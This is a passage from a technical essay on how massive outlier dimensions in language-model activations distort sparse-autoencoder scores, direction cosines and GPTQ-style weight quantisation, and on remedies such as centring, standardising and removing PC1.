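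Dividing all the targets in a layer by one number leaves the imbalance between them unchanged. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) subtracts a single mean from each layer's activations and divides by a single standard deviation, so that layers with large activations do not dominate the loss. For a, b and c, the pooled standard deviation is 577, and after division the variance of c is 3 and that of a is 0.000003.

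### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few learned directions. These are features in the interpretability sense, ideally one per concept. An encoder turns the hidden state x into a long list of numbers $z_f$, most of them zero, and a linear decoder computes

$$\hat x = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f ,$$

where $d_f$ is the direction of feature f and $z_f$ its strength at that token. For fixed strengths, finding the best b and $d_f$ would be ordinary least squares with the activations as targets. But training also learns the encoder and limits how many strengths can be nonzero, and all the coordinates share that budget.

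Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of their ten models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates, and used TopK to keep only the 64 largest feature strengths at each token. For most models they trained five SAEs that differed only in the random seed.

### Explained variance inside and outside PC1

The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. To see what this score measures, split the error $x - \hat x$ at each token into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the error is the sum of the two squared lengths, and the same holds after summing over all tokens. If T is the total variance, PC1 has $w_1T$ of it and the other directions have $(1-w_1)T$. Dividing the summed errors by T gives

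$$U = w_1\,U_{1} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}} ,$$

where U is the unexplained share of all the variance, $U_1$ the unexplained share of PC1's variance, and $U_{\text{rest}}$ the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance. PC1 alone holds 99.888%, so a reconstruction that copied PC1 and set every other direction to its mean would explain 99.89%. The other directions together hold 0.112%. The SAEs missed 0.037% of the total variance, which equals 33% of the variance outside PC1.

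| Model | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 21.7% |

By the usual score, the Qwen SAEs are the best of the six. Outside PC1 they are the worst.

The same formula holds for any prediction of hidden states. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) measured how linear the step from one layer to the next is, after centring each layer's hidden states and dividing them all by a single norm. The scores were close to 1 in every model, but they dropped significantly when computed only on what each layer adds to the previous layer's hidden state. Outliers that persist from layer to layer would raise the first set of scores, as would anything else that the residual stream carries forward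 unchanged.

### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan ranked the features of each SAE by importance. To measure a feature's importance, they set its strength to zero, gave the language model the altered reconstruction, and recorded how much the model's prediction loss rose. They counted a feature as recurring if an SAE trained with another seed had a feature whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models gave similar results.

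This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. If a token needs the value A along PC1, one feature pointing along PC1 can supply it with strength A. Two features tilted 80 degrees away from PC1 on opposite sides can also supply it, with strength 2.9A each, because their sideways parts cancel. The pair can tilt towards any direction at right angles to PC1, so there are infinitely many exact solutions, and TopK doesn't favor any one of them. Deleting one feature of the pair breaks the cancellation and leaves a squared error of 8.3A², but deleting both leaves only A². Each feature therefore looks very important, even though another seed would have produced a different pair.

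Two experiments support this account. In the first, Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88 to 100% as much damage as deleting the whole feature.

In the second, they added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty is then A for the single aligned feature and 5.8A for the tilted pair. In GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. But PC1 did not end up in a single feature. The number of partly aligned features grew from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, though most of them now recurred. The penalty's effect also depends on the training set-up, since the same nominal penalty strength left almost no features active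 in another series of GPT-2 runs.

The size of the effect also depends on how one deletes a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero strengths with other nonzero values of the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any change to the training, compared with 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's.

### Training with PC1 removed

To address this, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the output. In the models where important features had recurred less often than average, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

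| Model | Top 50 recurring, standard | Top 50 recurring, PC1 removed | Unexplained outside PC1, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 21.5% |

The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models. Part of the reason is that, at tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the rest of the hidden state. The comparison slightly favours the new method, which uses the PC1 value in addition to 64 active features. When the new method was limited to 64 values in total, 99% of the improvement remained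 in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models.

The fix matters less where PC1 is less dominant. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 has 70 to 78% of the variance, most of the important features already recurred without it. Even after the fix, the SAEs left 11 to 28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and only 44 to 68% of all features recurred, not just the top 50. The fix changed the accuracy of classifiers that used 20 SAE features by less than one percentage point on average. The method therefore mainly corrects which features look important, and it improves reconstruction only slightly outside Qwen.

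Correcting the ranking doesn't require retraining. Excluding features whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 removes 0.7 to 3.9% of them, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 then recur.

Crosscoders, which rebuild two sets of activations from one list of feature strengths, have the same problem. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, including two layers and two training checkpoints. Removing PC1 from both sets raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 3–4% to 83–93% and cut the error outside PC1 by 21–31%.

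### A cosine that one coordinate dominates

Outliers can also distort a comparison between directions. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models represent negation the same way in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they averaged the difference in hidden states between 150 negated sentences and the matching affirmative ones, and then computed the cosines between the four resulting directions.

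In Gemma-3-4B the average cosine was 0.960, which suggests nearly identical directions. But one coordinate, number 443, was about 2,000 times as large as the median coordinate and held 86 to 93% of each direction's squared length. After setting it to zero, the average cosine was 0.643. If a coordinate holds a share ρ of the squared length of both directions, with the same sign, and the remaining coordinates have cosine r, then

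$$\cos = \rho + (1-\rho)\,r .$$

With ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.64, this gives 0.96, whatever the coordinate has to do with negation.

| Model | Cosine, all coordinates | Cosine, largest coordinate set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.658 | 0.657 |

In Gemma-3-1B, the outlier lowered the cosine because its share of the squared length ranged from 0.2% in one language to 52.7% in another. Without the outliers, all the models have similar cosines, so the Gemma models appeared to differ from the others because of one coordinate in each.

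Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the outlier matters for steering. Adding or subtracting the direction made the models insert or drop a negation in translations, and setting the outlier to zero changed the success rate by less than one percentage point on average. Steering therefore does not need the outlier. However, they rescaled each direction to its original length after zeroing the outlier, which made the other coordinates about three times as large in the two bigger Gemma models, so the test does not show the effect of removing the outlier alone.

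### What a score should report

Total explained variance should be reported with a second metric. One option is to compute R² separately for each coordinate. *Jump to Conclusions* averages these values over the coordinates, so a single outlier in GPT-2 counts for 1/768 of the score. Per-coordinate R² fails if a rotation has spread the outlier over many coordinates. For example, if a rotation spreads c's variance equally over all three coordinates, a map that reproduces the original c but loses the original a and b scores above 99.999% in every coordinate. The error outside PC1 reveals this failure because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

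Errors along PC1 also matter. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 value in Qwen-2.5-7B with the average, the model's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. An error in one outlier can also spread to the other coordinates through normalisation. Suppose one coordinate is 2,000 and the other 4,095 are each about 0.5. If a map predicts 1,000 for the outlier, RMSNorm divides by about half as much, so every other coordinate comes out about twice as large as it should. Outliers can also be hard to predict. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted the average hidden state of each vocabulary item from layer to layer, and their predictions scored better when they left the outlier dimensions out of the analysis.

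Errors in high-variance directions do not always matter most. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted rotations between the hidden states of models trained on different languages. The total error was large, but 93% of it lay outside the ten directions in which the target varied most, and the paper concludes that it has little functional effect. That conclusion may not follow from variance alone, because *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* found that the eight highest-variance directions in GPT-2 affected the output about a fifth as much as random directions did. In Pythia and Qwen models, however, the high-variance directions at the final layer roughly matched the important ones.

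A more direct test is to put the predicted activations into the model and measure its performance. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a map between two models that fitted well in normalised units but produced vectors with a length of about 0.85, while the receiving model's hidden states had a length of about 69. Correcting the length did not restore the model's performance. R² can also rank maps wrongly. When Whipp replaced the eleventh MLP with a linear map, the best map for Pythia-160M had an R² of 0.86 and raised perplexity by 12, while the best map for GPT-2 had an R² of only 0.67 but raised perplexity by 5.5.

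## Weight quantisation as a regression on activations

Rounding a layer's weights to a few bits is a least-squares problem with activations as the inputs. As with a probe, its conditioning depends on the matrix $X^\top X$. Engineers have solved this problem for many large models, so it shows how ill-conditioning affects results in practice. The effect depends on the solver. The standard method, GPTQ, quantises one coordinate at a time and handles oversized columns of $X$ fairly well. A newer method that updates all the weights together does worse than GPTQ unless it first rescales the columns.

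### Least squares on a grid

Weight quantisation looks for a matrix $\hat W$ on a coarse grid, for example 16 levels at 4 bits, that keeps $X\hat W$ close to the layer's original output XW. Without the grid the answer would simply be $\hat W = W$, with no error at all. With it, some error is unavoidable, and the question is where to put it. Let $e_j$ hold the rounding errors in the weights that feed output j. Then

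$$\lVert XW - X\hat W\rVert_F^2 = \sum_j e_j^\top H\, e_j, \qquad H = X^\top X .$$

Researchers call H the Hessian because it is the matrix of second derivatives of this error, up to a factor of 2. Each output has its own regression problem with the same H.

If the coordinates were uncorrelated, rounding each weight to the nearest level would be best. When they are correlated, rounding some weights away from the nearest level can reduce the error. For example, suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, each has weight 0.4, and the quantised weights must be whole numbers. Rounding both weights to 0, the nearest level, gives a mean squared output error of 0.608. Rounding one to 0 and the other to 1 gives 0.088, because each coordinate is a good substitute for the other.

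### GPTQ step by step

GPTQ finds such substitutions by rounding in sequence and letting the remaining weights make up for each error. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, used it to compress models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours on one GPU. For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run some calibration text through the model and add up $xx^\top$ over the tokens to get H. Recent studies often use 128 passages of 2,048 tokens.
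2. Add a damping constant δ to the diagonal of H, equal to 1% of the average diagonal entry.
3. Compute the lower-triangular matrix Ψ for which $(H+\delta I)^{-1} = \Psi\Psi^\top$.
4. Round the weights that multiply the first coordinate, for all outputs at once.
5. Correct the weights of all later coordinates, then round those of the second coordinate, and so on.

(Frantar and colleagues write the weight matrix the other way round, so for them the weights of one coordinate form a column.) If the weight $w_t$ becomes $q_t$, the correction to each later weight is

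$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + (q_t - w_t)\,\frac{\Psi_{jt}}{\Psi_{tt}} .$$

Without damping, the ratio for a and b in the example is −0.9. Rounding a's weight from 0.4 down to 0 therefore raises b's weight by 0.36, to 0.76, which rounds to 1.

An earlier method chose the next weight to round separately for each output, picking the one that would add the least error, so each output needed its own sequence of inverse matrices. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order works nearly as well. All the outputs can then share one factorisation, which makes quantisation fast enough for large models.

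The calibration data limits how good the result can be. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026), which studied models that run the same layers several times, reports that in one layer, an H built from the first pass alone had only 43 of 10,560 eigenvalues above a thousandth of the largest. GPTQ calibrated on the first pass alone did worse than plain rounding on five of nine checkpoints. When H included the first four passes, the first still supplied 99.5% of its trace, but perplexity fell from 14.67 to 12.97. Directions in which H is very small can therefore matter a good deal to the model.

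### Damping in practice

Frantar and colleagues added damping because their first version, which updated the inverse of H repeatedly as it went through the coordinates, accumulated rounding errors until the inverse had negative eigenvalues. The corrections then pointed the wrong way and could ruin the layer. This happened in at least a few layers of almost every model above a few billion parameters. Damping was enough for smaller models, but larger ones also needed step 3, which computes everything in advance by Cholesky factorisation. *CurveTQ* (2026) still uses the 1% default for every matrix.

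Damping also limits the size of the corrections. Suppose c has a variance of 1,000,000 and a correlation of 0.3 with a. GPTQ rounds c's weight first, with an error of 0.1. The best correction changes a's weight by 0.1 × 300 = 30, far beyond the end of a 16-level grid. With 1% damping, which is 3,333 here, the correction is about 0.009.

The same constant, however, nearly removes the useful correction between a and b. The ratio drops from 0.9 to 0.0003, so b's weight stays at 0.4 and both weights round to 0, as if GPTQ had ignored the correlation. The ridge penalty is again favouring outlier directions. Losing the correction hardly affects the total error in this extreme case, because an error of only 0.01 in c's weight adds 100 to it. The loss matters more if the outlier's contribution to the output is less important to the model than its size suggests.

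### The error adds up one coordinate at a time

*CurveTQ* proves an exact formula for the error that GPTQ leaves in one output:

$$e^\top H e = \sum_i p_i\,\eta_i^2 .$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the distance between the corrected weight and the level to which GPTQ rounds it. The pivot $p_i$ is the part of coordinate i's mean square that the coordinates still to be rounded cannot predict. In the example, b predicts most of a, so a's pivot is 0.19. Coordinate b is rounded last, so its pivot is its whole mean square, 1. The error is 0.19 × 0.4² + 1 × 0.24² = 0.088, as before.

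As long as the corrected weights stay within the range of the grid, each $|\eta_i|$ is at most half the grid step Δ. The error is then at most $\tfrac14\Delta^2\sum_i p_i$, and the sum of the pivots is at most the trace of H. Neither the smallest eigenvalue nor the condition number appears in this bound. An outlier still increases the bound through its size. For example, adding an uncorrelated c to a and b raises the sum of the pivots from 1.19 to just over a million.

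### Updating all the weights together

The most direct evidence on conditioning comes from experiments that change only the solver. Probing studies rarely compare raw and standardised activations with everything else held equal. In quantisation, a researcher can switch the rescaling on or off while keeping the objective, model and calibration text fixed, and use the compressed model's perplexity to measure the loss in quality.

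Lucas, Makni and colleagues (2026), in *ADMM-Q*, ran such a test. Their method keeps two copies of the weights, a continuous one and one on the grid, and pulls them together over up to 300 rounds. If W is the original matrix and $\hat W$ the current copy on the grid, each round sets the continuous copy to

$$(H+\rho I)^{-1}(HW + \rho \hat W - V),$$

where ρ is a penalty on the difference between the copies and V accumulates past differences. It then rounds the result to get a new $\hat W$, and ρ grows over time. A final search shifts pairs of weights by one grid level wherever that lowers the error.

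If we ignore V, the continuous copy is a weighted average of W and $\hat W$ along each eigenvector of H, and the share of W is the ridge factor $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\rho)$. In the three-coordinate example at ρ = 100, that share is nearly 100% along the outlier direction c but less than 2% along the other two. The copy is already close to plain rounding along the ordinary directions but has barely moved from W along c, so no single value of ρ suits all directions.

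Lucas and colleagues therefore divide every column of X by its root mean square, which gives H a diagonal of ones, and adjust the grid to match. They tested each component on Qwen3-8B, rounding only the weights and measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Method | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 16 bits | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPTQ | 7.82 | 12.85 |
| ADMM-Q | 7.56 | 10.06 |
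| ADMM-Q without the final search | 7.58 | 9.93 |
| ADMM-Q without the growing penalty | 7.73 | 10.97 |
| ADMM-Q without rescaling | 8.03 | 14.68 |
| ADMM-Q without any of the three | 9.64 | 42.47 |

Rescaling matters more than either of the other components. Without it, the method loses its advantage and becomes worse than GPTQ at both precisions. At 3 bits, the increase over the original model is 2.5 times as large.

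According to Lucas and colleagues, GPTQ suffers less partly because it uses one diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian at a time, whereas their own update uses the whole matrix. A more precise reason is that each GPTQ correction is an ordinary least-squares fit of the column it has just handled on the columns still to come, and rescaling columns does not change the fitted values. In exact arithmetic and without damping, GPTQ would choose the same rounded weights before and after the rescaling, provided the grid is rescaled along with the weights.

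Lucas and colleagues also tried their method after SpinQuant's learned rotation, on LLaMA-3 8B with 3-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The full method reached a perplexity of 8.02, compared with 8.50 for GPTQ. Removing the rescaling raised it to 9.44, removing the final search to 10.93, and removing the growing penalty to 11.52. A rotation tends to even out the diagonal of H without changing the condition number, so there is less for rescaling to correct. The two tests used different models and activation precision, so the rotation may not account for the whole difference between them.

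The paper gives the damping constant as 1% of the sum of the diagonal, which is probably a slip, since GPTQ uses 1% of the average. Using the sum would keep the condition number below about 101 and leave little for the rescaling to fix.

### When the factorisation fails

Poor conditioning can also harm GPTQ itself, through step 3. Zhang and Saab (2026), in *GPTQ-intrinsic LoRA*, add a small full-precision correction to the rounded weights, so that the layer computes

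$$X(\hat W + V_r R).$$

The columns of $V_r$ are the r directions along which the activations have the largest second moment, so they are likely to include the outlier directions. R is a matrix with r rows. LLM.int8() keeps the outlier columns in 16 bits, whereas this method keeps the outlier directions, so it should still work if a rotation has spread them over many columns. In the error bound, the correction replaces the sum of all the squared singular values of X with the sum of those after the first r, apart from a damping term. In the three-coordinate example with r = 1, that sum falls from 1,000,002 to 2 per token.

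To find R, Zhang and Saab append the r columns $XV_r$ to X and run GPTQ on the wider matrix, but stop before rounding the extra weights. Those weights start at zero and absorb the rounding errors from all the others. The extra columns are exact linear combinations of the existing ones, so the wider Hessian is singular, and the usual Cholesky computation can fail even with the default 1% damping.

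That route, in the public GPTQ code, factorises H + δI, uses the factor to compute the inverse, and then factorises the inverse. Zhang and Saab avoid factorising the inverse directly:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the damped matrix, $H+\delta I = PSP^\top$.
2. Form the inverse square root, $PS^{-1/2}P^\top$.
3. Apply a QR factorisation to it, which gives an orthogonal matrix times an upper-triangular matrix G.
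4. Set $\Psi = G^\top$.

The product $\Psi\Psi^\top$ equals $G^\top G$, the required inverse, so the result is the same in exact arithmetic. The advantage is that the last factorisation works on the square root of the matrix, which is better conditioned. With 2,048 coordinates and 1% damping, the matrix can have a condition number of up to about 200,000, while its square root has one of at most about 450. QR has the same advantage over the normal equations when one fits a probe.

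Zhang and Saab then used the new factorisation in ordinary GPTQ, with no low-rank correction and the same damping:

| Model and precision | Original model | GPTQ, usual factorisation | GPTQ, new factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 18.83 | 24.33 | 23.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 bits | 18.83 | 49.01 | 47.67 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 15.64 | 25.90 | 22.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3 bits | 15.64 | 50.48 | 45.10 |

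The last two columns differ only in the arithmetic used, so numerical error must have raised the larger model's perplexity by several points. The gains for the smaller model may be within the variation between calibration samples, which Zhang and Saab do not report. On two vision transformers rounded to 2 bits, the two factorisations gave accuracies within 0.03 percentage points of each other. This fits Zhang and Saab's observation that activations in vision transformers are much less ill-conditioned than those in language models.

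One layer, the last linear layer of the MLP in the third block of both Qwen3 models, needed 5% damping even with the new factorisation. Its inputs have one singular value far larger than the others. Massive activations usually arise in the MLP of an early block, so this may be the layer that produces them.

The low-rank correction helped much more than the better arithmetic. At 3 bits and r = 64, it lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B to 20.49. Adding a correction of the same rank after GPTQ had finished gave 27.71 with the usual factorisation and 24.06 with the new one. Comparing with plain GPTQ at 3 bits overstates the gain, because the correction takes up space. In a square layer with 2,048 inputs, two rank-64 factors stored in 16 bits add one bit per weight, so the fair comparison is with GPTQ at 4 bits, which reached 22.42.

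### One condition number, very different costs

*HeRo-Q* (2026) describes the ill-conditioned Hessian of the model's loss as a key reason models degrade at low precision. It smooths the diagonal and learns a rotation before rounding, and reports the best or near-best results in most of its tests. Because it applies both changes, the overall results do not show whether the condition number is what matters. Li addresses that question for the Hessians of individual layers.

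Li measures the cost of GPTQ in bits per weight. One more bit halves the grid step and cuts the squared error to a quarter. The yardstick is WaterSIC, a 2026 method that gives each coordinate its own step size and stays within 0.255 bits of the theoretical limit for any H. GPTQ in this setting uses one step size for all coordinates. To reach the same error, it needs

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the } p_i}{\text{geometric mean of the } p_i}$$

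more bits per weight. The extra cost is zero if all the pivots are equal.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, with one eigenvalue of a million and the rest equal to 1. If the large eigenvalue belongs to a single coordinate, that coordinate's pivot is a million and the average pivot is 245, which gives a penalty of 4.0 bits. A rotation that spreads the outlier direction evenly over all the coordinates leaves the condition number at a million but reduces the penalty to 0.04 bits. Each coordinate then has a mean square of about 245, but nearly all of it is shared, so it can be predicted from the coordinates still to be rounded. GPTQ corrects the error along the outlier direction by adjusting the remaining weights. The last coordinate has no remaining weights to correct its error, so its pivot is 245. The one before it has a pivot of 2, the one before that 1.5, and the others are close to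 1, so the average is 1.06.

The trick fails when there are too many large directions for the last few coordinates to absorb. Li shows that if a fraction η of the eigenvalues has size μ, against about 1 for the rest, the outliers add about ημ to the average pivot when they line up with coordinates, and about η²μ/2 after a random rotation, provided η²μ is large. The following spectra all have a condition number of a million:

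| Eigenvalues | Extra bits, each direction in its own coordinate | Extra bits after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 is huge | 3.05 | 0.003 |
| 1 in 1,000 is huge | 4.70 | 0.21 |
| Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale | 3.1 | 1.65 |
| 15% are huge (the worst case after rotation) | 7.1 | 5.27 |

The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, so it does not distinguish these cases. After a rotation, the important quantities are the number of huge eigenvalues and the width of the bulk.

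Real layers resemble the top of the table. Li computed the cost for the same 96 Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 matrices, whose spectra have a few huge eigenvalues above a fairly narrow bulk. After a random rotation, the median cost was 0.041 bits, equivalent to about 6% more squared error. It was below 0.1 bits in 85% of the layers and 0.356 bits at most. The worst possible spectrum with the same condition number would have a cost between 2 and 5 bits. Deleting the largest 1% of the eigenvalues lowered the cost after rotation by only 0.005 to 0.02 bits, so most of it comes from the bulk.

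Rotation saved a median of only 0.15 bits over ordinary GPTQ on these layers, because their outliers do not line up perfectly with the coordinate axes. Such savings still matter at very low precision. At 2 bits per weight, rotating first cut the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B from 152.95 to 26.93 and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41.37 to 11.18. WaterSIC reached 26.06 and 10.37 without any rotation.

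These figures assume 1% damping. Without it, the overhead after rotation reached 0.63 bits in one layer, even with the numerically singular matrices left out. Rotation can also increase the overhead, because it changes the distribution of the weights and can make them harder to compress. In the attention input of Llama's first block, where some coordinates are nearly always zero, it raised the overhead from 1.31 to 1.68 bits.

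The theory covers weights rounded to a fine grid and stored with entropy coding, which uses fewer bits for common values than for rare ones. The formula's predictions matched measurements well at 3 bits and above, and were 0.02 to 0.03 bits too high at 2 bits. Most deployed models instead use a fixed number of bits per weight, with a separate scale for each small group of weights, and Li states that the theory does not apply to them. Rotation helps these models too, mainly because fewer corrected weights fall outside the grid's range. With a fixed 4 bits per weight, it lowered the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 11.97 to 7.52, compared with 7.22 for the unquantised model.

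## Centring, rescaling, whitening and removing the top direction

Most remedies for outlier dimensions change the activations before the fit. Standardising each coordinate is usually enough when every outlier has its own coordinate. If an outlier direction is spread over many coordinates, one has to find it and treat it separately, or whiten the data. Whitening always reduces the condition number to 1, but it gives directions that contain only noise as much weight as the rest.

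In the three-coordinate example, a and b have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and c has variance 1,000,000. The last column of the table applies after a rotation spreads c evenly over all three coordinates.

| Remedy | Condition number, c in its own coordinate | Condition number, c spread by a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 10 million |
| Dropping the first tokens, if c is large only there | 19 | 19 |
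| Subtracting the means | 10 million | 10 million |
| Standardising | 19 | 10 million |
| Removing PC1, or fitting it separately | 19 | 19 |
| Whitening | 1 | 1 |
| Float64 or an orthogonal solver | 10 million | 10 million |

### Dropping the first tokens

Massive activations at the first token are the easiest outliers to remove. Suppose c is 32,000 at the first token of every 1,024-token text and has variance 1 at all other tokens. Its variance over all tokens is then about 1,000,000. Dropping the first tokens removes only 0.1% of the rows and lowers the condition number from 10 million to 19.

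Doing this before any rescaling makes sense because those few rows also determine c's coefficient. Unless the target is also very large at first tokens, least squares gives c a coefficient near zero, and the fit loses whatever c encodes at the other tokens. Rescaling the column cannot recover that information, since it leaves the fitted values unchanged.

The resulting map does not work on the tokens left out of the fit. With 10,000 ordinary tokens and noise of variance 1, c's coefficient has a standard error of 0.01, so the prediction at a first token could easily be off by 320. Anyone who uses the map has to skip the same tokens.

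Dropping first tokens does not help with a coordinate that is large at most tokens, and it misses spikes elsewhere in the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still explained 99.7% of the variance after Delisle and Tan dropped the first tokens. A cutoff on the norm of the hidden state, such as five times the median norm, can find spikes at any position.

### Centring

Centring subtracts each column's mean, which removes the constant part of an outlier. If c had mean 1,000 and variance 1, the second-moment matrix would have a condition number of about 10 million, and centring would lower it to 19. In the actual example c has mean zero, so centring changes nothing. Centring also does little for a coordinate that spikes at a few tokens, because such a column's mean is small.

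Centring only requires storing d means and adding an intercept to the fit, which makes up for the subtraction. The order of operations matters in low precision because float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 1/16 apart. A program that forms $X^\top X$ first and subtracts the means afterwards can get c's variance of 1 wrong by several percent. Subtracting the means first, or adding up the products in float64, avoids this.

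Centring can also raise the condition number. If a had mean 0.95 and b had mean −0.95, the condition number of their second-moment matrix would be about 1, while that of their covariance matrix would still be 19. The lower number is misleading because it comes from a constant offset along the low-variance direction, and a constant can't help predict how the target changes from token to token.

### Standardising

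Dividing each centred column by its standard deviation $s_j$ turns the covariance matrix into the correlation matrix, which lowers the condition number in the example from 10 million to 19. After the fit, the coefficients go back to raw units:

$$w_j^{\text{raw}} = \frac{w_j}{s_j}, \qquad b^{\text{raw}} = b - \sum_j \frac{w_j\,\mu_j}{s_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of column j and b the intercept.

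Gao and colleagues replace a standard deviation of zero with 1. This handles a constant column but not one that hardly varies. For example, a coordinate near −58 recorded in bfloat16 can only take values 0.25 apart. Its variation may be mostly rounding error, but standardising gives it the same weight as any other column.

Spikes cause a different problem when columns are standardised. If a column spikes at a fraction p of the tokens and is close to zero elsewhere, the standardised spike is about $1/\sqrt p$, whatever its original size. With one spike in 1,024 tokens, the standardised spike is about 32, and the ordinary values of c shrink to a standard deviation of 0.001. The column then contributes almost nothing at ordinary tokens, which is another reason to drop the spiking tokens first.

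In the ADMM-Q experiments, leaving out a rescaling of this kind cost more accuracy than leaving out any other component.

### How close standardising comes to the best rescaling

Standardising is only one of infinitely many ways to rescale columns, and some other choice could give a lower condition number. Van der Sluis (1969), in *Condition Numbers and Equilibration of Matrices*, proved a limit on how much lower. If all d columns of X have the same length, then for every invertible diagonal matrix D

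$$\kappa(X) \;\le\; \sqrt d\;\kappa(XD).$$

The factor is d for the covariance matrix, because its condition number is the square of the centred data matrix's. Standardised columns are centred and have equal standard deviations, so they have equal lengths and the theorem applies to them.

For the proof, we scale X so that its columns have length 1, and D so that its largest entry is 1 in absolute value.

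1. One column of XD then has length 1, so the largest singular value of XD is at least 1.
2. The largest singular value of X is at most $\sqrt d$, because the squares of all the singular values add up to the sum of the squared column lengths, which is d.
3. The smallest singular value of XD is at most that of X, because no entry of D is larger than 1.
4. Dividing the bound in step 1 by the bound in step 3 shows that κ(XD) is at least κ(X)/√d.

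Van der Sluis remarked that the bound depends only on the smaller dimension of a least-squares problem. He considered equal scaling reasonably close to optimal because that dimension is usually not very large. But it is large for hidden states. With 4,096 coordinates, the theorem guarantees only that the condition number of the standardised covariance matrix is at most 4,096 times the best possible.

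*Fast and Near-Optimal Diagonal Preconditioning* (2020) adds a bound that does not depend on the number of coordinates, d. The condition number after standardising is at most the square of the lowest that any rescaling of the coordinates can achieve. If some rescaling achieves 19, standardising achieves at most 361.

The paper also shows that this bound is nearly tight, using matrices made of two blocks. For example, suppose there are two uncorrelated groups of 100 coordinates, all with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 1/11 in the first group and −1/109 in the second. The eigenvalues run from 0.91 to 10 in the first group and from 0.09 to 1.01 in the second, so the condition number is 109. Multiplying the variances in the second group by 9.9 would give both groups nearly the same range of eigenvalues and lower the condition number to 11.

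Standardising data that already had those unequal variances would therefore make its conditioning worse. *Optimal Preconditioning is a Geodesically Convex Optimization Problem* (2025) gives other examples in which standardising raises the condition number, and shows that a convex program can find the best diagonal scaling. Computing that scaling is seldom worthwhile for activations with outliers. In the three-coordinate example, standardising already reduces the condition number by a factor of more than 500,000, and no rescaling can bring it below 19.

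### When the outlier has no coordinate of its own

After a rotation has spread c over all three coordinates, standardising divides them by nearly the same number, so the condition number stays at 10 million. Van der Sluis's theorem implies that any other scaling of these three columns would still leave it at 3.3 million or more.

Rescaling columns stretches or squeezes the cloud of tokens only along the coordinate axes. If the cloud's long axis lies along a coordinate axis, squeezing that coordinate shortens it without changing the other directions. If the long axis runs diagonally, at the same angle to all three coordinate axes, any squeeze that shortens it also shortens the thin directions.

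Standardising therefore depends on outliers lining up with single coordinates, which they do in most trained transformers, though the architecture does not guarantee it. It should work less well in a model rotated for quantisation, or trained with an optimiser that does not favour individual coordinates, if the variance is still concentrated in a few directions.

### Taking PC1 out of the regression

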